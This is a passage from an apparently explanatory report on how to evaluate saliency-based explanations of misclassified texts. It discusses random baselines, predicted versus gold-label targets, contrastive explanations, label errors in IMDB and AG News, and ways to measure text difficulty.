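| 5 | 6 | 34.9 | 31 | 33.0 |
| 10 | −3 | 27.0 | 37 | 42.4 |
| 20 | −2 | 31.9 | 44 | 50.9 |
| 30 | 6 | 31.0 | 54 | 52.6 |
| 40 | 16 | 33.0 | 49 | 54.1 |

On IMDB, random words account for none of the drop at 10 or 20 words but almost half of it at 40. The difficulty of the 100 reviews is the same in every row, so this variation suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how much text people saw. Most of the average drop of 4.6 points comes from the 40-word row. That row's 16-point drop only just exceeds its margin of error, so the pattern fits a floor effect but doesn't prove one.

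Another useful comparison is between the datasets when people saw a similar share of the text. Forty words are about 17 percent of an average review, and five words are 13 percent of a news item. In both cases the mean drop for the seven methods is 33.0 points. Random words match 16 of those points on IMDB and 31 on AG News. The datasets still differ, but much less than in the overall figures of 15 and 92 percent.

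The subtraction has a different problem on AG News, where the average item has only 38 words. Twenty random words therefore include about half of any method's top 20, and at 40 words both conditions usually show the same text. Accuracy with random and salient words must then fall together, even if the model gave all the weight to the wrong words, so the 20- and 40-word rows could overstate the share due to difficulty. This is less of a problem in the five-word row, where random words still match 31 of 33 points.

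### When good words point both ways

The IMDB result might be an effect of the percentage scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, points out that two effects may add up on one scale but appear to interact on another, because probabilities can't go below zero or above one. A common alternative is to use odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

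On IMDB, the odds of recognising a review from random words fell 17 percent, from 0.77 to 0.63. If difficulty had reduced the odds for integrated gradients by the same proportion, its accuracy would have fallen from 81.8 to about 79 percent. It fell to 32.8 percent, so using odds instead of plain subtraction changes very little. On AG News, the same calculation gives an expected accuracy of 39.5 percent for integrated gradients on misclassified items, and plain subtraction gives 38.2. The observed figure is 37.4, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on the scale either.

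A more serious objection is that a text's difficulty can make salient words less informative about its label for reasons that don't apply to random words. In the invented review with superb acting and a flat script, a perfect explanation might highlight "superb", "gorgeous", "flat" and "watch", and people who see these words will disagree about the label. Random words such as "the", "is", "though" and "at" would give them no evidence even if the review were a simple complaint.

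An example with numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each worker who sees the salient words of a clear review has a 70 percent chance of choosing the gold label, and that the chance with random words is 45 percent. In a mixed review the salient words support both sides, and the chance falls to 40 percent. Random words contain a little less useful evidence than before, so the chance with them also falls to 40 percent. The majority vote on IMDB turns these chances into the following scores:

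| Words shown | Clear review | Mixed review | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient words | 84 percent | 32 percent | 52 points |
| Random words | 41 percent | 32 percent | 9 points |

Subtracting the random baseline's drop would attribute 43 points to the model, even though the model in this example weighted exactly the right words and the explanation showed them accurately. The whole drop comes from the mixed reviews. The voting rule makes it look larger by turning a 30-point fall in each worker's chance into a 52-point fall in the score.

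The invented scores are close to the published averages for integrated gradients, which fell from 81.8 to 32.8 percent, while random words fell from 43.4 to 38.8 percent. This doesn't prove that the misclassified reviews were mixed, but it means the IMDB averages are compatible with either a great deal of model failure or almost none. Making the same measurements more precisely wouldn't show which is true.

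### Reading almost the whole news item

If people saw practically all of an AG News item, which words were chosen no longer matters. Their accuracy then shows whether readers can recover the gold label from the text itself, so we can judge difficulty without any subtraction.

The examples in the workers' instructions suggested that the 40-word condition comes close to this, and dataset statistics support that. Le Bail and colleagues report an average of 38 words for an AG News item, *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) gives about 40, and *LEAP* (2023), which describes a method for testing language software, gives 43. The figures vary with how each paper counts words. Some items are much longer, though. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 44 tokens and a maximum of 221. If the sampled items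 have typical lengths, people saw many items in full and most of the text in nearly all the others.

The accuracies at 40 words support this, because the spread on misclassified items, from 21 to 26 percent, is no wider than chance would produce. Accuracy on these items averages 23.6 percent over the eight conditions, compared with 77.1 percent on correctly classified items.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the misclassified news items were inherently difficult. An error counts as a model failure only if the text contains words that settle the gold label. If most of these items had contained such words, people who saw almost the entire text should have recognised far more than a quarter of them. Ambiguous items, wrong gold labels or an overly rigid set of classes would each explain the low score. The item about an Indian software company's shares is an example of the rigid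 classes.

However, not all of the missing three quarters are bad items. Even when the classifier was right, workers missed about 23 percent of the items at 40 words, although BERT-base had found enough evidence in them. They read English text without punctuation on a Japanese platform, completing about 100 tasks in 18 minutes. Some failures may also be ties or "I don't know" answers, so it is unclear how often workers disagreed with the gold label.

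Some AG News errors are plainly the model's fault. Le Bail and colleagues found that Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, classified the basketball item as World, although any reader would call it Sports. They traced the error to the repeated abbreviation "AFP", the name of the news agency, which activated an internal feature linked to world events. Two features linked to sport were also active but didn't outweigh it. Items like this could make up part of the quarter that people did recognise.

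Integrated gradients had its best result, 50 percent accuracy, with its top five words, but accuracy fell to 26 percent with 40, so five words can make a label look clearer than it is. For example, "software" and "exporter" alone might suggest Science to someone who would choose Business after reading about the share offer. We therefore can't use the 50 percent to estimate how many items the model should have got right, because a careful reader of the full text might disagree with the gold label.

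### What the IMDB experiment leaves out

IMDB has no comparable column because 40 words are only about a sixth of an average review. The classifier's limit of 256 tokens also probably cut many reviews short, since Sun and colleagues give an average length of 292 tokens for IMDB.

Truncation adds a cause of error that the subtraction doesn't represent. A reviewer may spend several paragraphs on a film's strengths and only then explain why it fails. If the software discards the end, as it normally does, the remaining text may support the wrong label. The review is easy for a human who reads all of it, and the model didn't misjudge any word it received. *DocBERT* (2019) reports that cutting IMDB reviews to 256 tokens reduced BERT's accuracy to below that of a much smaller and older type of network. Sun and colleagues tested BERT with a limit of 512 tokens and found that it made slightly fewer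 errors when it received the beginning and end of a long review (5.42 percent) than when it received only the beginning (5.63 percent).

The error rates of other classifiers give some independent support for the contrast between the datasets. Le Bail and colleagues trained several models on both. On IMDB, BERT-base misclassified 6.5 percent of the test reviews, while the larger DeBERTa-v3-Large and GPT-J misclassified about 3.4 and 3.5 percent, so roughly half of BERT's error rate was avoidable. On AG News, BERT-base and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J both misclassified 7.0 percent, and DeBERTa-v3-Large misclassified 5.4 percent.

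All three models date from 2021 or earlier, and error rates alone don't show whether they failed on the same texts. Still, a much larger model makes just as many mistakes on short news items, as one would expect if many of those items had doubtful labels. The improvement on IMDB suggests that many of the reviews BERT-base misclassified contained usable evidence. This is consistent with the small drop in the random baseline but doesn't depend on it. Some of that evidence may have been in the part of the review that the 256-token limit removed.

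## Should the explanation point to the predicted class or to the correct one?

The crowdsourcing study counts an answer as right only if it matches the gold label. On a misclassified text, an accurate explanation of the prediction should highlight words that suggest the wrong class, so people who see only those words should guess wrongly. If the explanation targeted the predicted class, a low score against the gold label can therefore be a sign that the explanation worked.

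### Two lists of words for the same mistake

The invented review from earlier praises the cast and the photography, calls the script flat and mentions two glances at the watch. Its gold label is negative, but the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 82 percent. The table shows how much five of the review's words might add to each logit. For simplicity, both logits start at zero and the other 15 words add nothing.

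| Word | Added to the positive logit | Added to the negative logit |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| gorgeous | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| cast | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| watch | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| flat | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 |

For one misclassified review, a saliency method returns "superb", "gorgeous" and "cast" as its top three words when it explains the predicted label, and "flat", "cast" and "watch" when it explains the gold label. Both lists accurately describe the same model and review, but they would lead most readers to opposite answers about whether the model failed or the review was hard.

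Researchers who compare saliency scores with human rationales have a good reason to explain the gold label, because annotators mark the words that support that label. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT and two older types of network in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They ranked the words by saliency and measured agreement with the annotators by average precision. For each word the annotators marked, this measure computes the share of marked words among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares.

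Suppose annotators mark "flat" and "watch" in the review. These words come first and third in the ranking for the gold label, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. They come last and second to last in the ranking for the predicted label, so the average precision there is 0.08. The higher figure shows that the model connects the right words with the negative class. It doesn't explain why the model called the review positive, and nobody could calculate it for a new review without a gold label.

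In a task with two classes, the choice of target sometimes makes no difference. The two class probabilities add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If a gradient method explains the probability rather than the logit, each word's score for one class is its score for the other with the sign reversed. Ranking words by absolute score then gives the same result for both classes.

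### What the 50 percent could mean

The target class is unknown for the misclassified texts that Lu and colleagues tested, although their released code should show it. This matters most for the study's most surprising result, that people recognised 50 percent of the misclassified news items from the five words integrated gradients ranked highest.

If the software explained the gold label, it started with the correct answer and picked the five words that best supported it. From the item about an Indian software company's share offer, labelled Science, it could have picked "software" and left out "stock". A score of 50 percent would then be modest, because even this one-sided selection failed to convince people for half of the items. The score would show that the model had linked some words to the right class but had given more weight to others. The comparison with random words would also be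 unfair, because those words were chosen without using the label.

If the software explained the predicted label, the result is much stranger. The five words that most pushed the model toward the wrong class would have led people to the right class for half of the items. Either the model associated informative words with the wrong class, or the scores did not reflect what influenced it. The 29 percent for vanilla gradient might then be the better result, if the words led many of the other readers to the model's class.

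The published numbers give conflicting hints. On AG News, the five-word advantage of all-layer attention, which needs no target class, fell from 27 points on correctly classified items to 9 on misclassified ones. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which do take a target class, changed little, going from 33 to 35 points and from 15 to 13. Their advantage would persist like this if the software had given them the gold label.

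On IMDB, however, the five-word advantage of integrated gradients fell from 49 points to 2, which fits the predicted label better. People recognised 74 percent of the correctly classified reviews from the method's top five words. If the words were equally persuasive when the prediction was wrong, people could recognise at most 26 percent of the misclassified reviews, and they recognised 21 percent. With ten words, however, the same reasoning gives a limit of 19 percent, and people recognised 44 percent. The changes in advantage also have margins of error of up to about 17 points, so the tables aren't enough to determine the target class.

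### A test that rewards the wrong answer

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed a test that gives credit when people guess the predicted class, even if that class is wrong. They argued that a convincing explanation of an error can help developers understand a model's weakness and write new training examples to fix it.

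Their classifiers were small convolutional networks, which detect telltale phrases of two to four words. One network sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and another sorted abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy with every class counted equally, were 0.90 and 0.94.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine ways to select the evidence, including two random baselines, one for single words and one for phrases. LIME selected single words. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) each had a word version and a phrase version. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the words. The other two methods selected phrases: Grad-CAM-Text, an adaptation of the image method Grad-CAM, and a set of decision trees trained to imitate the network's final layers.

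Each of three tasks used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Three crowd workers answered each Amazon question, and one student or graduate in a relevant subject answered each arXiv question. A right answer earned 1 point if the person was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. In the first two tasks, people could also state no preference, which scored zero.

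In the first task, people saw the evidence from a good network and a worse one that had predicted the same class, and chose the one that seemed more reasonable. On Amazon, no method did significantly better than random highlights. On arXiv, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks were right, but −0.01 and −0.10 when both were wrong. So people found it hard to spot the worse network from its errors.

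The second task is closest to the experiment by Lu and colleagues. People saw only the top three words or phrases and guessed the class of the text, and the predicted class counted as the right answer. The third task was meant to help people correct uncertain predictions. They saw the predicted class, its probability, and three pieces of evidence for and three against it, and they got credit for choosing the gold label. The table lists average scores from −1 to 1, first for correctly classified texts and then for misclassified ones.

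| Evidence chosen by | Task 2, Amazon | Task 2, arXiv | Task 3, Amazon | Task 3, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.53 / −0.43 | 0.32 / −0.30 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.54 / −0.55 | 0.29 / −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.50 / −0.45 | 0.31 / −0.34 |
| LRP, words | 0.26 / −0.01 | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.50 / −0.54 | 0.33 / −0.44 |
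| LRP, phrases | 0.45 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.60 / −0.43 | 0.60 / −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.37 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.47 / −0.53 | 0.28 / −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.47 / −0.01 | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.59 / −0.49 | 0.33 / −0.30 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.51 / −0.42 | 0.56 / −0.45 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.60 / −0.40 | 0.29 / −0.50 |

In the second task, LIME's score on Amazon fell only from 0.74 to 0.64 when the network was wrong. Its advantage over random words was nearly the same for correct predictions (0.64) and errors (0.62). Word-level LRP, by contrast, fell from 0.26 to about zero. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees find good evidence for the predicted class whether or not it's correct, while LRP and DeepLIFT do so only for correct predictions.

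Scoring the same answers against the gold label would reverse this ranking. Amazon reviews have only two classes, so every vote for the predicted label of a misclassified review is a vote against its gold label. LIME's score would change from 0.64 to −0.64, and word-level LRP would be among the best methods at 0.01. A study that uses only the gold label can therefore give the lowest score to the method that best explains why the model was wrong.

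On misclassified arXiv abstracts, random phrases scored 0.25 in the second task, while confident guesses among the three classes would have averaged about −0.33. People who saw three random phrases therefore tended to choose the same wrong class as the network. Some of these abstracts probably read like papers from the predicted field, which would make them hard inputs rather than clear model failures. The score is only a rough indication because it comes from 50 abstracts with one answer each.

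Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used only predictions with a probability above 0.9 in the second task, partly to avoid ambiguous texts, so all the errors were high-confidence ones. Evidence for a low-confidence error would probably be less convincing. Agreement between the Amazon workers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. Atanasova and colleagues cite the study as an example of human evaluations that mostly reflect what annotators find reasonable, not the properties of the method.

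The choice of label can't explain why LIME came first in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment and last in Lu and colleagues'. In the latter, LIME did badly even on correctly classified texts, where the predicted and gold labels are the same. The two experiments also used different models and different amounts of computation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni fitted LIME's linear model to 5,000 altered versions of each text, whereas Lu and colleagues used their software's default settings.

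### When the prediction is visible

In the third task, every method scored below zero on misclassified texts. The random baselines suggest that this was because people followed the predicted class and probability on the screen. With random words, which can't have helped them much, people scored 0.53 on the Amazon reviews that the network had classified correctly and −0.43 on those it had misclassified. The best method on the misclassified reviews, the decision trees, scored −0.40, hardly better than random words.

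Hiding the prediction, as Lu and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but someone investigating an error would normally know which class the model chose. The two designs therefore test different things, and a method can do well in one and badly in the other.

An explanation of the wrong class can reveal the right one, as it did for one abstract in the third task. The network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science, the gold label, 0.07. LRP returned "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. These phrases come from machine learning, and the participant confidently chose computer science. The same answer would have lost a point in the second task, even though this odd evidence exposed the network's mistake.

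The 50 percent on AG News could have arisen this way if the software explained the predicted label. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* describes a similar problem in systems that answer questions about pictures. The attention map often highlights the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong, which misleads users. The paper proposes a second map that marks the regions where the model is likely to make mistakes.

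### Why this class and not that one?

Neither of the two lists for the invented review fully explains the error. The classifier chose positive because the positive logit was higher than the negative one, so the quantity to explain is the lead. A contrastive explanation takes this difference as its target. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, define it as

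$$D(x) = y_p(x) - y_f(x)$$

where y_p is the logit of the predicted class and y_f the logit of an alternative, called the foil. For a misclassified text, the natural foil is the gold label.

For input times gradient and integrated gradients, a word's contrastive score is its score for the predicted class minus its score for the foil, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. In the review, "superb" gets 1.8, "gorgeous" 1.3, "cast" 0.1, "watch" −0.5 and "flat" −1.2. "Cast" scores close to zero because it raises both logits by similar amounts, as a word common in all kinds of film reviews might. It helps explain why the logits are high, but not why the model predicted positive.

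The five scores add up to the positive class's lead of 1.5. Words that favour the positive class contribute 3.2, and words that favour the negative class take away 1.7. A developer can see from this that the model counted the flat script and the watch against the positive class, but would need to give them almost twice as much weight to change its prediction. People have to read the whole review to judge whether it should have done so.

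Eberle and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations are closer to how people explain a label. For two-class sentiment, the contrastive and ordinary explanations of a RoBERTa model highlighted almost exactly the same words, with an agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that with only one alternative, the ordinary explanation already includes the contrast. So a contrastive explanation might have changed little on IMDB, while on AG News it could separate the gold label from two other classes that the model didn't choose.

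They then asked people to mark the reasons for a label in 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators explained why the person was, for example, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The second group marked about four words, compared with eight for the first. In one surgeon's biography, only the first group marked "medical degree", which a physician would also have.

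The models' explanations changed much less. Across all five occupations, explaining a label against a foil instead of on its own changed the agreement of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models with people by at most 0.06. A contrastive target therefore doesn't guarantee a clearer list, even with several classes. All of these models are from 2020 or earlier, and the study compared rationales for the gold label instead of looking for the causes of errors.

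The foil can also be a whole group of classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions a saliency map can answer by whether they name an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group. "Why a husky?" and "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" concern single classes, while "Why a dog?" concerns a group. If a model classifies a general medical abstract under tumours, a developer could ask why it chose tumours over the general class or why it chose any specific disease at all, and different words may answer each question.

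Elisha and colleagues also propose a measure for explanations of why a model prefers class B to class A. They remove the highlighted parts of an image in steps, from 10 to 90 percent, and record the probability of A minus the probability of B after each step. If the saliency map is right, this difference should increase. For a misclassified text, B would be the predicted label and A the gold label. Their experiments don't test this case, because the researchers treated the classes with the highest scores as the truth. They also used only image classifiers.

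### Can people use an explanation of a mistake?

Showing maps for both classes seems like a simple solution if nobody knows which class a map explains. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants misclassified animal photographs, each with a map for the true class and a map for the predicted class, and asked them to rate how well the maps justified the error. The average ratings for nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38 on a five-point scale, where 3 means "neither agree nor disagree".

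Another of their experiments casts doubt on these ratings. Participants saw four maps of one photograph, each for a different class, and had to find the map for the true class. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Participants chose correctly 43.9 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, but only 23.7 percent with FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from several layers. Yet FullGrad had the second-highest rating for justifying errors, so people seem to have approved of its maps without being able to tell which class they explained. Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents, and the classifier was VGG-16, an image model from 2014.

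*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) explains image classifiers with short phrases, which can be easier to interpret than saliency maps. Its method, FaithTrace, translates each candidate phrase into a direction in the classifier's internal representation of the image. It then calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the predicted class's logit, and returns the phrases with the largest effect.

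In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Two older methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which fit many birds. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. This phrase is useful because it points to the class the classifier wrongly predicted. Someone who saw only "wetland habitat" would be unlikely to guess a jay, so a test that compares the reader's guess with the correct label would count the explanation as a failure.

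Yamauchi and colleagues also tested 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. With a ResNet-18 classifier, none of FaithTrace's top three phrases lowered the predicted class's logit, compared with 28 percent for TEXTER, the strongest older method. But this comparison favours FaithTrace by design, because FaithTrace chooses its phrases by the quantity the test measures. The training photographs are better evidence for the heron example because they don't depend on the score.

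A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can also do harm if its reader has to decide whether to trust the model. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied this with questions about short passages. They collected 156 explanations from 40 people, either as highlighted words or as written reasons. Another 136 people then judged an AI's answers, half of which were wrong by design. Some saw the human explanations, others saw explanations from ChatGPT, integrated gradients or a variant of LRP, and control groups saw none.

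Participants found human highlights more helpful than machine ones. But participants who trusted the AI more, were more satisfied with the explanations or found them more helpful tended to do worse at the task. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw its highlights performed best on average. Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma because an explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer by making it look well supported.

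The evidence for this is correlational. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, so the study doesn't prove that better highlights made people perform worse. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which also gave an advantage to anyone who was suspicious from the start. Trust would have helped much more if the AI had been right 95 percent of the time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more persuasive explanation is better. A convincing account of the error helps a developer who already knows that the prediction is wrong, but a user who doesn't know may be better served by an explanation that looks odd.

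### Counting four kinds of answer

For each misclassified text, researchers could record the share of votes for the gold label, the predicted label, any other class, and "I don't know", instead of a single accuracy figure. They would do this separately for words that explain the predicted label, words that explain the gold label, and random words, and show each version to different people.

The following invented shares, in percent, show what this would add.

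| Words shown | Gold label | Predicted label | Another class | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, explaining the predicted label | 15 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Method B, explaining the predicted label | 15 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Method A, explaining the gold label | 55 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Random words | 15 | 20 | 10 | 55 |

When scored against the gold label, methods A and B look equally bad and no better than random words. But A's words for the predicted label led 70 percent of people to the model's answer, 50 percentage points more than random words did, so they offer an understandable reason for the mistake. B's words left most people without an opinion. Most people took A's words for the gold label as evidence for the correct class, so the model connected at least some useful words with that class.

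All four shares are also needed for the random words. If the random words had led 50 percent of people to the predicted label, the text itself would lean towards the wrong class, and Method A's 70 percent would be much less impressive. Something similar may have happened with the arXiv abstracts. If many people chose a class that was neither predicted nor correct, that would suggest that the visible words are informative but the classes overlap. For example, people might label a company's stock offering Business when the gold label is Science and the model chose World.

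If the data that Lu and colleagues released include the individual votes, anyone can calculate the shares for IMDB, because the predicted label of a misclassified review is always the opposite of the gold label. AG News has three possible wrong labels for each item, so the calculation would also need the classifier's predictions.

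## How can the difficulty of a text be measured without the explanation?

Lu and colleagues used excerpts to judge how hard the texts were, so their results depend on which words people saw. Having people read the whole text is more direct. Researchers also estimate difficulty from how models behave, which is cheaper, but they can mistake a model's weakness for a property of the text.

### Three meanings of "difficult"

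Careful readers may disagree about how to label a text, as they probably would for a review that calls the cast superb and the script flat. They may also agree with each other but not with the gold label, because the label is wrong. Or they may all find the gold label obvious while models keep misclassifying the text, perhaps because the reviewer is being sarcastic.

A misclassification can be attributed to the text or its gold label if readers disagree about the label or the label is wrong, because the text then doesn't clearly support it. If people find the text easy, the fault is the model's, and calling the text difficult only restates that the model failed.

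A classifier can still fail on a text that is ambiguous or mislabeled. If it is 99 percent sure about a review whose label readers disagree on, it is overconfident, whichever label the dataset records. With more than two classes, the prediction can be wrong even if the gold label is too. The news item about Tata's shares is labeled Science and probably belongs in Business, but a classifier that chose Sports would still be wrong.

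### Asking people to read the whole text

If several people classify the full text, researchers can calculate how many chose the gold label and how much they disagreed. A common measure of disagreement is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of readers who chose class c. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and, with two classes, 1 if the readers split evenly. The table shows invented results for three reviews with a negative gold label, each read by ten people.

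| Review | Readers who chose the gold label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed opinions | 6 of 10 | 0.97 |
| Wrong gold label | 1 of 10 | 0.47 |
| Clear to people, misclassified by the model | 9 of 10 | 0.47 |

Entropy can't distinguish a mislabeled review from a clear, correctly labeled one, because it ignores which class the readers agreed on. Accuracy distinguishes them, but it can be low either because readers agreed on another class or because they were confused, so the two measures are most useful together.

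Both measures are noisy when only a few people label each text, as in the crowdsourcing study, which collected five votes per text. Annotators can also be careless. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) therefore treats labels as measurements with error. It estimates an item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators, such as one person's habit of choosing the same class when in doubt.

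### How researchers find wrong labels

Having several people reread every text in a large dataset is expensive, so researchers usually use a model to pick out texts that may be mislabeled. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did this for ten datasets, including IMDB, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning, which compares each recorded label with the predicted probabilities of a classifier that was not trained on that text. The method estimates how many labels are wrong, then flags that number of texts, starting with those where another class's probability exceeds the recorded class's by the most.

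The method flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews as possibly mislabeled. Five crowd workers checked each flagged review, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. They confirmed 725 errors, or 2.9 percent of the test set.

That figure combines two kinds of difficulty. For 173 reviews, or 0.7 percent of the test set, a majority of the workers chose the opposite label. For the other 552, the workers reached no majority. Many of these are probably ambiguous, with no single correct label.

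The rate is also a lower bound, because nobody checked the reviews that the method didn't flag. When experts examined a sample of unflagged pictures from ImageNet, a large image dataset, they found problems with 16 percent of the labels. This raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6 percent to about 20 percent. Human checkers can also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, the annotator accepted 29 percent of the control labels known to be wrong.

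Large language models can also flag texts to recheck. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared the models' answers with the original labels in several datasets and found that the two differed on up to about 40 percent of the examples. Experts relabelled examples from these disagreements and found a considerable number of label errors in every dataset, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct answers.

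Northcutt and colleagues did not include AG News, and the evidence for that dataset is less conclusive. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) examined a BERT-base classifier that misclassified 475 of the 7,600 test items, and grouped items that similar training examples had influenced. In one group, the classifier labelled all 45 business stories as World, including one about rising sales at the British supermarket chain Tesco. These look like model failures. Another group had 139 items about businesses and their technology, almost all misclassified. The paper suggests that their gold labels may be wrong, but gives no confirmed error rate. If every label in that group were doubtful, its items would account for about 28 percent of the classifier's errors.

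*NatCat* (2020) reports that its RoBERTa classifiers often mistook science and international news for business, and that most human errors were also between closely related categories.

### Why label errors gather among the mistakes

Even a label error rate of 2 or 3 percent matters, because an accurate model's predictions will differ from most of the wrong labels, and each difference counts as a mistake.

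Suppose a dataset has 10,000 texts in two classes, 200 of them with wrong labels, and a classifier's predictions match the recorded labels for 94 percent of the texts. The other 600 count as mistakes. If the classifier is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled texts, it must predict the true class for 95.8 percent of each. It therefore predicts the true class for 192 of the 200 wrongly labelled texts, and these 192 make up 32 percent of its recorded mistakes. The other 8 are among the 9,400 texts counted as correctly classified.

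The concentration increases with accuracy, as the same calculation shows for three classifiers on a dataset with 2 percent wrong labels:

| Recorded accuracy | Wrong labels among misclassified texts | Wrong labels among correctly classified texts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 94 percent | 32 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 97 percent | 66 percent | 0.02 percent |

A sample of misclassified texts can therefore contain many wrong labels even if the dataset as a whole is fairly clean. There is evidence of this from images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* includes an estimate that 47 percent of the labels are wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong.

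The calculation assumes that the classifier hasn't learnt to repeat the labelling mistakes. If it reproduced half of the wrong labels, wrong labels would account for only 17 percent of its recorded errors in the example. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such learning in image models. On ImageNet pictures with a clear labelling error, the model that agreed best with the original labels ranked 29th of 34 on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. However, they had used a related model, ResNet-50, to flag the errors, which may have favoured models like it.

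For IMDB, the confirmed label errors allow a rough estimate of how many misclassifications could stem from label problems. Le Bail and colleagues reported an error rate of 6.5 percent for BERT-base, or about 1,625 of the 25,000 test reviews. If BERT-base contradicted every label that the crowd workers had rejected, reviews with a clearly wrong label would make up 11 percent of its errors, and reviews without a majority another 34 percent. Confirmed label problems could thus explain at most about 45 percent of BERT-base's errors on IMDB. The rest would include both model failures and doubtful labels that confident learning had missed.

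### Mistake or legitimate disagreement?

When one of four annotators chooses a different label, that person may have made a mistake or seen a sensible reading that the others missed. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by asking annotators to explain their choices and later judge the explanations.

The task was natural language inference, in which annotators read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 pairs, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a sentence to justify each choice. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers called a label an error if nobody who had chosen it still approved of their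 own explanation.

In one pair, the first statement says that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents for each preprint. The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the first statement gives no upper limit. One chose contradiction and another chose entailment, but both later rejected their own explanations, which left neutral as the only label. The original disagreement had therefore come from mistakes.

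Over the whole dataset, 129 of the 878 labels turned out to be errors, affecting 188 of the 500 pairs. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after annotators withdrew their mistakes, which suggests that many pairs support more than one answer. These pairs came from a collection that already had conflicting labels, so the rates will be lower in ordinary data. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because their colleagues' explanations persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake.

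The same method could apply to film reviews. If a reader calls the invented review positive because of the acting and still stands by that reason a month later, the review is ambiguous. If the reader had overlooked the complaint about the script, the positive label was a mistake, and the review is clearer than it seemed from the first round of votes.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would have about 15 errors in its top 100. The best method based on a model's behaviour during training had 24, GPT-4 had 46, and a ranking by the other annotators' judgements had 47. GPT-4 had the advantage of seeing the written explanations, which were not available to the training-based methods. The training-based methods also put between 18 and 30 labels in their top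 100 that were neither errors nor from pairs with several valid labels. These labels were hard for the model even though the annotators saw no problem with them.

### Measuring difficulty with a model

Two of the three training-based methods in that test come from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. A model usually passes through its training data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each epoch, the researchers record the probability that the model gives to the gold label. The average of these probabilities is the text's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

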